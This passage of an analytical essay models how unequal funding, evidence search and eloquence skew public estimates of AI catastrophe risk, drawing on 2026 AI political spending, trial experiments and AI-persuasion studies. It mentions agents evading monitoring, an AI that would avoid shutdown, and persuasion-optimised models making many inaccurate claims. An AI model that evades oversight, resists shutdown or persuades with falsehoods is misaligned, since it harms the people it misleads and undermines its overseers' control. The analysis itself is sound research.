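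In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey get a simpler prediction from a model in which two adversaries pay for information that everybody sees, and a decision-maker then acts on it. If one adversary's costs go up, that adversary collects less information and the other collects more, presumably because a lead is worth more when the opponent can't afford to challenge it with new information.

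In laboratory tests, subjects behaved much as the model predicted. They bought more information when their own costs were low and when their opponent's were high. They made mistakes in 15% of their choices. They were much more prone to buying too much information (39%) than too little (8%), and they hardly improved over 40 rounds.

This is mildly good news for an audience. When one side is handicapped, the other side replaces some of the lost information, and people tend to search more than they should. But the replacement is harmless only because all the information is public. In the coin-tossing model, the richer camp's extra runs make the audience's estimate worse.

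### Diminishing returns to searching

The damage from a lopsided search also depends on how the audience uses the evidence. The adversarial judge described earlier looked only at each side's most favourable finding and took the midpoint between the two. Suppose the findings scatter around the truth in a bell curve, and one side makes ten times as many as the other. The figures below are averages, in standard deviations from the truth.

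| Doom camp's findings | Skeptic camp's findings | Doom camp's best | Skeptic camp's best | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | +1.54 | −1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | +2.51 | −1.54 | +0.48 |
| 1,000 | 100 | +3.24 | −2.51 | +0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | +3.85 | −3.24 | +0.31 |

If one standard deviation is 10 percentage points, having 100 findings against 10 shifts the judge by about 5 points. The doom camp would need 1,000 findings against the same 10 to shift the judge by 8.5 points. A tenfold advantage also shifts the judge less when both sides have searched more. More searching doesn't protect an audience that counts everything, because a tenfold advantage in runs multiplies its odds by 10 however many runs there are.

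The protection comes from the bell curve's thin tails, which make extreme findings very rare. Some kinds of material have long tails. If the chance of exceeding a given value is inversely proportional to the square of that value, collecting ten times as many findings roughly triples the most extreme one. The strangest transcript from a million chatbot conversations may be far more alarming than the strangest from a thousand.

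### What the two sides spend

Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $79 million for or against AI across 68 House and Senate seats in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

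Even these figures are hard to compare. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reports that Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but NOTUS found only $50.3 million in the super PAC's official filing for that year. The larger figure may include pledges and money for affiliated groups. Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the other network, announced $80 million in funding by the end of June 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that $20 million of the nonprofit's funding came from Anthropic, whose executives and staff also supplied much of the $3.4 million that the related Public First super PAC raised in the second quarter.

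Most of the election money was spent on candidates, so the two announced totals don't measure how many test runs each side could afford. If they did, r would be 0.64 and a true rate of 20% would look like 14%. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from official records that the networks put $50.7 million into the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress in Manhattan.

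By Sataua's later count, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher used his victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them. In a Florida House race, the candidate backed by Public First's Republican arm also lost, although that arm spent about three times as much as Leading the Future's Democratic arm.

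Leading the Future did no better in South Carolina. Two super PACs that Stan links to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. In races like this, opponents used the money as an argument against the candidate it supported. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. That month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

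A few races can't show that money has no effect, because advocates may spend most where their candidate is in trouble. Win rates are even worse evidence, because a group can raise its rate by backing favourites. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, the model for the AI groups, advertised a success rate of about 92% after the election. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. A legislator who took the 92% at face value would overestimate the danger of opposing the network.

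Lobbying costs less than elections but goes on all year. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, from the Norwegian news site digi.no, gives *Financial Times* figures for federal lobbying in the first half of 2026: about $6.5 million for Google, $5 million for Microsoft, $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Anthropic had nearly tripled its spending and by the second quarter was outspending the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company. Not all of this lobbying is about AI, let alone catastrophic risk. The companies also lobby about data centres, and Meta and Google have many other interests in Washington.

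Most philanthropic money goes to the worried side. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, announced in February 2025 that it planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research within five months. That is about seven times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

Company researchers have an advantage that doesn't show up in budgets. They can test a model before its release, run those tests at what the computing costs the company, and examine the model's internals. Outsiders usually have to wait for the release and pay the retail price. In the formula, the company has a low c, so it can have a large share of the evidence without spending more than anyone else.

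### Who is the richer side?

People in both camps describe their opponents as the rich ones. Public First's network formed to counter Leading the Future, which had launched months earlier with around $100 million. On the other side, skeptics such as the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt complain that a few very wealthy donors support a network of organisations warning of AI doom. Alexander's essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* answers the related suspicion that companies promote fear of AI for their own benefit.

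Both complaints can be correct, because they are about different kinds of spending. Investors and companies that want light regulation have given heavily to election campaigns, while donors who worry about catastrophe have paid for much of the independent research on it. The research money is closer to what r measures for a reader trying to estimate p(doom), but the election money may matter more for a legislator deciding how to vote.

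The totals also depend on which side Anthropic belongs on. The Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in political giving by AI companies, executives and investors, and it groups OpenAI and Anthropic together as one industry seeking influence. Moving Anthropic's money to the worried side changes the balance considerably. But Anthropic isn't part of the doom camp in the way MIRI is. It builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world, and a law that satisfied Public First could leave Yudkowsky and Soares almost as worried as before.

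### What the money buys

Most of this spending is meant to change policy, not anyone's estimate of the danger. An advertisement that unseats a legislator can change the law even if no voter's p(doom) changes. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe campaign contributions as a mixture of bribes and payments for access, and count lobbyists' salaries and offices as the real costs of persuasion.

Even honest persuasion can change a reader's verdict without changing their estimate of the probability. The reader who ended at an 18% chance of catastrophe supported restrictions when the harm from an unrestricted dangerous technology was 9 times the loss from restricting a harmless one. If a lobbyist persuades this reader that the loss would be a little over twice as large, the ratio falls to 4 and the threshold for supporting restrictions rises from 10% to 20%. The reader then opposes restrictions but still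 puts the chance of catastrophe at 18%.

A rich camp's victory therefore doesn't show that the public rejected the poor camp's forecast, and it would be a mistake to adjust a p(doom) by the ratio of campaign budgets. The multiplier applies only to money that produces evidence the audience then counts.

### Repetition

A side with more money can also repeat its message more often. In a 1986 model by the economist Roger Congleton, which Skaperdas and Vaidya summarise, the audience treats each repetition of a message as if it were another experimental observation. Either side can then defeat any campaign by the other by adjusting its own, so the contest never settles. When Congleton assumed instead that a message reaches the audience only some of the time, the contest did settle, but the two sides could spend more than was good for society.

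Experiments suggest that real audiences are less easily swayed by repetition. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed people different mixtures of arguments for and against a proposal to limit urban growth, then asked for their views on it. Other people had rated the arguments beforehand, judging some strong, such as those about preserving open space or economic cost, and others weak. Strong arguments moved opinion and weak ones mostly didn't, even when people saw them twice. When people saw strong arguments from both sides, their average opinion was close to that of people who had seen no arguments.

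In the experiments, a weak argument could even hurt its own side when it appeared against a strong one, so a well-funded camp may do worse by repeating a poor argument than by saying nothing. But "strong" here means that people found the argument persuasive, not that it was sound. The experiments therefore don't show that a true position can win against a better-funded one, and a rich camp can pay to find out which arguments persuade people.

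Timing matters more than the 2007 experiment suggests. In a later study, Chong and Druckman separated the competing arguments by days or weeks, and many people sided with whichever they had heard most recently, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Repetition may help mainly by reminding people of what they have forgotten. A camp that can afford to keep advertising until the day of a vote therefore has an advantage it would not have in a single debate.

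Attention to one danger doesn't necessarily reduce attention to another. Critics of the doom camp often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

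### Equal time for unequal evidence

Journalists often try to correct for unequal resources by giving each side the same space, but the coin-tossing model shows how this can mislead readers. If an editor prints ten disobedient runs and ten obedient ones, a naive reader will conclude that the agent disobeys half the time, whatever the true rate is. If both camps instead had the same stake and the same price per run, the skeptic camp in the example would have four times as many items to publish, and the reader would arrive at 20%. A fair contest needs equal means of searching, and giving each side equal space can hide the difference in how much they found.

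Critics call this false balance, and it affects people even when they have the correct figures. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were split. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

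Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke found a similar effect in 2013 with news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Readers of an article that presented both sides were less certain that vaccines were safe and more likely to think experts were divided than readers of an article that reported only the evidence against the link.

Vaccines are an easy case because the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. The AI dispute has no such settled answer, so an editor can't call a debate unbalanced merely because it gives LeCun as much time as Yudkowsky. But such a debate gives a distorted picture of the spread of expert opinion. Viewers who see only those two may conclude that experts are certain one way or the other, when many researchers give catastrophe a modest but serious probability.

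Counting articles wouldn't reveal whether coverage is fair, for much the same reason. If 80% of the evidence favours one camp, accurate reporters will give that camp more space, and a researcher who knows only the amount of coverage can't tell whether it reflects accuracy or bias. Newspapers also had good reason to write about dangerous AI after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, whatever the two camps were spending. A useful measurement would compare what reporters published with what they could have published, for example by comparing the share of alarming test results that reached the news with the share of reassuring ones that did.

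## What unequal eloquence does when the evidence is shared

Money and access affect which evidence an audience sees, but much of the argument about AI risk concerns facts that both camps already know. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from podcast interviews and found about 7,500 contradictory pairs. Current facts made up 39% of the premises in these pairs but only 19% of the root disagreements, those that didn't follow from another disagreement. Forecasts and claims about causes made up two-thirds of the root disagreements. In a dispute like this, advocates compete mainly over what the facts mean, and the better speaker may win.

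### Rival readings of the same facts

Froeb and colleagues modelled a court in which everyone has the same evidence. Each party proposes an account of how the evidence arose, and the judge adopts the account that seems to fit better. Fit means likelihood, the probability of the observed evidence if the account is true.

In an AI version of their example, a certain kind of agent evaded its monitoring 20% of the time in one test and 50% in another. The camps disagree about the average over all the tests someone might run. Each camp proposes a curve that describes this average and how results scatter around it. The curve that best fits the two results has an average of 34.9%.

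If the judge can always tell which curve fits better, both camps have to propose that curve. If the doom camp claimed 45%, the skeptic camp could claim 34%, fit the results better and win. The doom camp could then win by claiming 34.9%. Any exaggeration lets the other side win with a better fit, so the judge arrives at the best reading even though they couldn't have worked it out alone.

A judge who sometimes misjudges fit makes exaggeration worthwhile, because a bold claim now has some chance of winning. In the worked example, a camp's odds of winning equal the ratio of the two fits, and the camps settle on these claims:

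| | Claimed average | Distance from the best estimate | Claimed scatter (standard deviation) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom camp | 50.7% | 15.8 points | 21 points | 43% |
| Skeptic camp | 25.3% | 9.6 points | 14 points | 57% |

The average verdict is 0.43 × 50.7% + 0.57 × 25.3%, or 36.2%. That is 1.3 points above the best estimate, although the claims are 25 points apart.

The small error favours the camp with the less likely and more extreme reading. The best estimate of the rate is below 50%, which leaves more room above it than below it. Overstating the rate therefore worsens the fit to the evidence less than understating it by the same amount. If the two results had been 50% and 80%, the skeptic camp would have had this advantage.

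A judge who picks one side ends up either 16 points too high or 10 points too low. A public of such judges would be nearly right on average, but no individual judge would be close. A judge who mixed the two claims in proportion to their credibility would reach 36.2% every time.

A simplified version of the model gives a formula for the exaggeration. Let λ measure how well the judge tells good fit from bad, so that the odds of winning are the ratio of the fits raised to the power λ. Suppose also that a claim's fit falls off in a bell curve, with standard deviation s, as the claim moves away from the best reading in either direction. Each camp then exaggerates by

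s/√λ

Quadrupling the judge's λ halves the exaggeration. Quadrupling the amount of evidence does too, because s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. Froeb and colleagues simulated 250 sets of evidence at each size from 2 to 100 observations, and the average bias shrank towards zero as the sets grew. They also found that as the judge improves, the verdict gets close to the best reading before the claims do, because the two sides' exaggerations largely cancel.

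At the other extreme, λ is zero and the verdict is a coin toss. The camps then have no reason for restraint and claim 0% and 100%. The judge can't tell the arguments apart, which is different from being gullible. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a similar explanation of why some AI models, used as legal decision-makers, respond little to the stronger of two arguments. LeCun's p(doom) of 0% and Yudkowsky's of almost 100% match the model's prediction for an audience that can't judge fit at all, but we would expect the same numbers from two people who sincerely hold those views.

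### Saying that the evidence shows little

The doom camp in the example also claims more scatter in the test results than its rival does. If results vary by 21 points, two fairly low ones are weak evidence against a high average. Froeb and colleagues call this an "obfuscation strategy" and show that it is the best choice for the side with the less favourable evidence. The other side does better by insisting that the evidence is informative.

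People on both sides of the AI dispute make arguments of this form. Field asked the experts he surveyed what they found implausible in a passage about AI. One skeptical reply was "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another respondent objected that the passage extrapolated from a graph, and that nobody can use trends to predict the future.

On the doom side, Yampolskiy gives little weight to the past countermeasures that reassure LeCun, since an existential risk allows no second chance. He also discounts reassuring safety checks, because he thinks formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification) never gives complete certainty and a self-modifying system could always store some of its code elsewhere.

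Any of these people may be right. Honest statisticians also call weak evidence weak, and nobody in the model lies about the facts. But a reader can check whether a speaker applies the same standard to evidence that supports their own side. For example, someone who refuses to extrapolate the growth of AI abilities shouldn't rely heavily on the record of past technologies that turned out fine, and someone who sets that record aside because AI is unprecedented needs a reason to trust trends measured on today's systems.

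### A multiplier for eloquence

Froeb and colleagues assume that either side could present the best reading equally well. To represent unequal skill, the kind of bias studied by Farmer and Pecorino is more useful. Suppose the audience in the coin-tossing model counts each of the doom camp's results k times because the doom camp presents them so well. Its estimate is then kH/(kH + T), and each camp publishes until another item is worth just what it costs:

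doom camp: kT/(kH + T)² = c/p

skeptic camp: kH/(kH + T)² = c/(1 − p)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives H/T = p/(1 − p), so the camps still publish the two kinds of result in their true proportions. The audience then distorts them:

final odds = k × true odds

Suppose the true rate of disobedience is 20%, each run has a cost of 0.002, and k is 4. The camps then publish 25 disobedient runs and 100 obedient ones. The audience treats the 25 as if they were 100, so it estimates the rate at 50%. The skeptic camp has no reason to correct this by publishing a larger share of the results, because the doom camp's eloquence changes the value of one more item by the same factor for both camps.

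The multiplier r, for unequal stakes and costs, has the same effect on the final odds as k, the multiplier for unequal eloquence, but it needs a different remedy. When k is 4, the published results are still in proportion, so a reader who ignored the speeches and counted the results would get 20%. That doesn't work when r is 4, because the published results are themselves out of proportion.

Even a moderate k changes what a reader concludes. A reader for whom the right answer was 18% would end at 31% if k were 2 in the doom camp's favour, and at 10% if it were 2 in the skeptic camp's.

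Eloquence also affects how far the camps exaggerate. In the bell-curve version of the contest, let k be the factor by which eloquence multiplies the odds that a judge prefers the more eloquent camp's reading. In the table below, one unit is the exaggeration that two equally eloquent camps would choose.

| k | Eloquent camp's exaggeration | Rival's exaggeration | Eloquent camp's chance of winning | Average error in its favour |
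|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 58% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 0.72 | 66% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 0.59 | 74% | 1.10 |

The more eloquent camp uses part of its advantage to make bolder claims, while its rival moves closer to the best reading of the evidence. When k is 4, the eloquent camp exaggerates almost twice as much as its rival and still wins two thirds of the time. The more moderate camp is closer to the truth here, but an audience shouldn't take that as a sign of honesty, because the weaker camp moderates its claims out of necessity.

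More evidence limits this kind of eloquence because it shrinks the unit. If one unit is 10 points, a k of 4 shifts the average verdict by about 7 points, and quadrupling the evidence reduces that shift to about 3. In the coin-tossing model, more evidence doesn't help. Halving the cost of a run doubles the number of published results but leaves the audience at 50%. Whether more evidence helps therefore depends on whether a gifted speaker makes one overall account more appealing or makes every point seem weightier.

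### What good advocates achieve

The effect of a lawyer's skill is hard to measure because good lawyers tend to get promising clients. Philadelphia's way of assigning lawyers avoided this problem. From April 1993, the city assigned every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to its public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) compared the two groups' outcomes in cases from 1994 to 2005. The public defenders lowered their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, their chance of a life sentence by 62% and their expected time in prison by 24%. The effects looked far smaller when they analysed the cases with older methods that don't use random assignment.

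If the private lawyers' clients had faced an even chance of conviction, a 19% reduction would lower it to about 40%, which is equivalent to a k of about 1.5 for the defence. But courtroom skill was only part of the difference. The public defenders worked in teams of two lawyers, with investigators and their own money for expert witnesses, while private lawyers had to ask a judge for funding. Judges and lawyers also told Anderson and Heaton that several features of the system made the private lawyers less likely to prepare as well. Some of the 1.5 should therefore be counted in r rather than k.

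Experiments on persuasion come closer to measuring eloquence alone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the policy by text chat with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. All the persuaders drew on the same ten policy positions, so differences between persuaders reflect how they argued.

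| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points. None of the 275 individuals tested in the first two studies was reliably more persuasive than the AI systems.

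Each of these conversations had only one persuader, so they don't show what happens when an AI system faces a capable opponent. We can estimate the effect roughly by assuming that opposed effects subtract and that agreement behaves like a probability. A reader who started at 50% and heard an AI system on one side and an elite debater on the other would then end at 54.6%, which corresponds to a k of 1.2. If a random member of the public replaced the debater, k would be 1.4. The unequal budgets and costs considered earlier could easily produce a larger multiplier than either.

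The AI advantage came largely from volume. The AI systems wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the coached debaters matched them. Spoken debate imposes similar limits on everyone, so the AI advantage may not carry over to it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI models in earlier experiments, though conversations tended to persuade better than single messages.

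Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the shift produced by AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by humans was no longer detectable.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2026 experiments, false claims didn't count against the advocate who made them. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner had told them was inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

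Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that the most persuasive AI systems were less accurate. They tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The set-ups designed to persuade as strongly as possible made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all set-ups, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Someone talking to a system built for persuasion would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims and between 6 and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate across all set-ups.

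The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. If an advocate checked every claim, each one might therefore be little less persuasive, but the advocate would probably make fewer of them. In a contest where the side that makes more claims wins, the careful side is at a disadvantage even if neither side intends to deceive.

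### Which arguments about AI are easy to put well

None of these experiments was about AI catastrophe, but they give some idea of which arguments benefit from good presentation. Vividness seems to help the doom camp, which can tell a story about how the world ends. Each added detail makes such a story more gripping but less likely to be true exactly as told. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance. Skeptics have vivid material too, such as the chatbots that botched simple addition.

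Field tested the effect of vividness by giving each of his experts one of four passages at random. One was a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Another, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI systems won't reliably pursue human values. The third was an older warning about technology in general, and the last was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Field found no significant difference in how far the passages changed people's opinions, though readers rated Russell's the most convincing. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

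Stories also persuaded no better than facts in the persuasion experiments. In 2025, AI systems told to concentrate on facts and evidence were more persuasive than those told to use storytelling or appeals to moral values. In 2026, human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who relied on information. Either camp may therefore be more persuasive with a long list of facts than with a frightening scenario or a funny anecdote. The doom camp can list incidents with AI agents, and the skeptic camp can list failed predictions of disaster.

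Brevity probably helps the skeptics a little. On the podcast, pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, so a strict time limit would cut slightly more from the pessimists' case. The idea that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI takes one sentence to state, and 35% of Field's respondents agreed with it. The usual answer is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, and 63% of the sample had at most heard of the term. But the pessimists can at least state their conclusion briefly, as Yudkowsky and Soares did in a six-word title.

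Technical fluency can help either camp, depending on whose vocabulary the audience considers relevant. Among Field's respondents, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always switch a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the safety research, but people who already worry about AI may also be the ones who learn its terms. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, which a skeptic could cite as the more serious gap. A listener who knows neither vocabulary can't tell which gap matters more from who sounds more expert.

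### Whether eloquence tracks the better case

The 2026 experiments do not support the idea that true claims persuade better. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, while the number of all claims, true or false, explained 89%. One camp may still argue better because it is right, since true facts are easier to find than convincing falsehoods on some subjects, and talented people may prefer to defend a position that survives scrutiny.

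Even so, neither the Philadelphia study nor the persuasion experiments can refute the suggestion that the right side argues better, because both were designed to hold the merits constant. The city assigned defendants to lawyers without regard to guilt, and the debaters and AI systems argued for the same policies. Both are good evidence that skill affects verdicts when the merits are equal, but they do not show how often the more skilled advocate is right when advocates choose their own side, as Yudkowsky and LeCun did.

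A reader who believes that eloquence and being right go together can treat eloquence as evidence. Suppose the side that is right has the better speakers 60% of the time. If the doom camp has the better speakers, the likelihood ratio in favor of its view is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a reader swayed by a k of 1.5 has made no mistake. A k of 4 would be justified only if the side that is right had the better speakers 80% of the time.

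It is easy to count the same evidence twice when reasoning this way. If a speaker is fluent because she knows many relevant facts, and the reader has already weighed those facts, her fluency is no further evidence. An audience vote after a public debate on AI reflects the arguments and the delivery together. A reader can separate them by reading the arguments as numbered premises, which is how Koçak and colleagues set out those of LeCun and Yampolskiy. This removes most of the effect of the speaker's skill, but also anything the delivery revealed about how well the speaker understood the subject.

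## Experiments in which the right answer was known

Nobody can yet check whether an audience's opinion about AI catastrophe is right, so researchers instead give people a question with a known answer, let opposed advocates argue over it and count the mistakes. Psychologists and economists have done this with mock trials since the 1970s, and computer scientists with AI debaters since 2018. In some of the older experiments, researchers fixed only the balance of the evidence, which is enough to measure how far a procedure distorts that balance.

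### Mock trials with a known balance of evidence

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the best-known early experiments. In a review of their 1975 book, Diamond and Zeisel describe one about prejudice. Half of the subjects first heard a series of cases suggesting that a certain action was usually unlawful. Everyone then heard 50 short facts about a new case, 25 suggesting that the action was lawful and 25 that it was unlawful. Some subjects heard all the facts from one person, and the others heard them from a prosecutor and a defender. The earlier cases made guilty verdicts more common, but less so among subjects who heard two advocates. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what an advocate says because they expect bias, and are less critical of a presenter they think is balanced.

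*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested how advocates search for evidence. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a case about a stabbing in a tavern. They bought facts with points they wanted to keep, then chose which facts to pass to the judge. Half were advocates, who believed their pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters controlled what share of the facts favoured each party.

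| Who presented the facts | 25% of discovered facts favour the party | 50% favour the party | 75% favour the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral attorneys | about 25% | about 50% | about 75% |
| Two opposed advocates | 36% | about 50% | 64% |
| An advocate for the party and a neutral attorney | 33% | 60% | 88% |

The table shows the share of the facts reaching the judge that favoured the party. Two advocates gave the judge an accurate picture when the facts were evenly split, but they made a lopsided case look closer than it was. The coin-tossing model explains this well. Advocates with 25% of the facts on their side bought an average of 27.5 facts, while opponents with 75% on theirs bought 17. If each had presented only the facts that favoured their own side, the judge would have seen about 7 for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger, or 35% for the weaker side. In the earlier notation,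 the weaker side had an r of about 1.6 because it tried harder.

Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in the extra searching that adversarial attorneys do when early discoveries go against their client. If those discoveries happen to be unrepresentative, the extra search offsets some of the error, whereas neutral attorneys pass the error on to the judge. But if the discoveries are accurate, the extra search makes the better case look weaker than it is.

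The advocates didn't bring more facts to the judge overall. Pairs of every kind presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, and only the underdogs searched significantly harder than neutral attorneys. This is some evidence that advocates don't generally find more facts, but it doesn't test Dewatripont and Tirole's argument directly. The neutral investigator in their argument works alone and earns nothing for an inconclusive result, while the neutral students worked in pairs for pay that didn't depend on the verdict.

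Diamond and Zeisel doubted that the underdog effect would occur in real legal practice. Each student had only one case, but a busy lawyer with many cases may neglect the weak ones. The two AI camps are more like the students, since MIRI can't drop the case for doom for a more promising one. If the evidence about AI risk strongly favours either camp, a contest between equally funded camps may therefore make the question look more evenly balanced than it is.

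In the last row of the table, where a neutral attorney faced an advocate, the evidence the judge received was tilted by 8 to 13 points towards the advocate's client. This result may be more troubling, because a scientific panel that carefully reports both sides could be at the same disadvantage against a determined partisan.

### Who knows what to ask

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment, first published in 2000, in which one party knew a hidden fact that should have made him lose the case. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) summarises the design. In the adversarial version, the referee was passive while "Mr. Right" and "Mr. Wrong" controlled the evidence. In the inquisitorial version, the referee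 ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

When only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the hidden fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and produced more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue to the hidden fact, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

The likely reason is that somebody has to ask the decisive question. If Mr. Right knows nothing about the hidden fact, he doesn't know what to ask, so letting him ask the questions helps little. A referee who questions both parties about whatever seems unclear is more likely to find the fact by chance. Once Mr. Right has a clue, he has both the knowledge and the motive to pursue it. He can do that himself under the adversarial procedure instead of depending on the referee to ask, as he must under the inquisitorial one.

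Parts of the AI dispute resemble each version. If only a company's staff know that a worrying test result exists, outside critics are like a Mr. Right without a clue, and an investigator with the power to question the company should do better than a public debate. If a former employee tells the critics which test to ask about, they should be allowed to ask. The forecast of catastrophe resembles neither version, because the two camps share most of their evidence and no party is known to be hiding a fact that would settle it.

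*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) examined cases in which the decisive fact never came out. In Shin's theory, a judge should then hold silence against the better-informed party, but the referees didn't reason that way. According to Guerra and colleagues, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these cases. Adversarial referees were more inclined to divide the money equally, much as a reader might split the difference between LeCun and Yudkowsky. The advantage Shin found may therefore depend on someone telling the audience how to interpret silence.

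Guerra and colleagues also ran an experiment, in which litigants spent less and careful defendants won more often under inquisitorial rules. But they represented an inquisitorial judge by giving the party in the right a head start, so the experiment can't show whether such a judge would work out who was right.

### Two informed experts, one of them paid to mislead

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) gave 324 students mathematics problems rather than legal cases. Each problem had two possible answers, and students had 60 seconds to choose. A correct choice earned 50 cents and a wrong one lost 50 cents. For each problem, two other students saw the right answer and acted as experts. One earned money for every student who answered correctly, and the other for every student who answered wrongly. Everyone knew how the experts were paid, but the students answering didn't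 know which expert was which.

In theory, the students should have ignored both experts, since either might be lying. The table shows how much the experts raised the chance of a correct answer in practice, compared with students who worked alone.

| Rules for the experts | Increase in the chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Each states an answer | 14 points |
| Half the time, the experimenter replaces false answers with true ones | 23 points |
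| The experts exchange reasons | 44 points |
| $1 fine for lying | 51 points |
| The experimenter always replaces false answers | 54 points |
| $15 fine for lying | 56 points |

The 14 points in the first row were not statistically significant, and they exclude the additional benefit when both experts told the truth. Two truthful answers raised the chance of being right by 37 points. Students seem to have assumed that experts with opposed interests were right when they agreed. This was a good rule, since both experts lied about the same problem only twice. It should also work for readers of the AI dispute, who can trust a claim about what present systems can do more when LeCun and Yampolskiy both make it than when only one of them does.

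Fines worked mainly by making the experts more truthful. The $1 fine worked almost as well as the $15 fine, even though an expert could earn up to $5.50 by successfully lying to the usual group of 11 students.

When the experts exchanged reasons, each could give up to three and respond to the other's, and the students then read a transcript. One expert always told the truth and the other always lied, so the students saw a contradiction every time. They still did far better than students who heard only the two answers. This is the most encouraging result for public argument, because nobody punished the liar or checked the facts.

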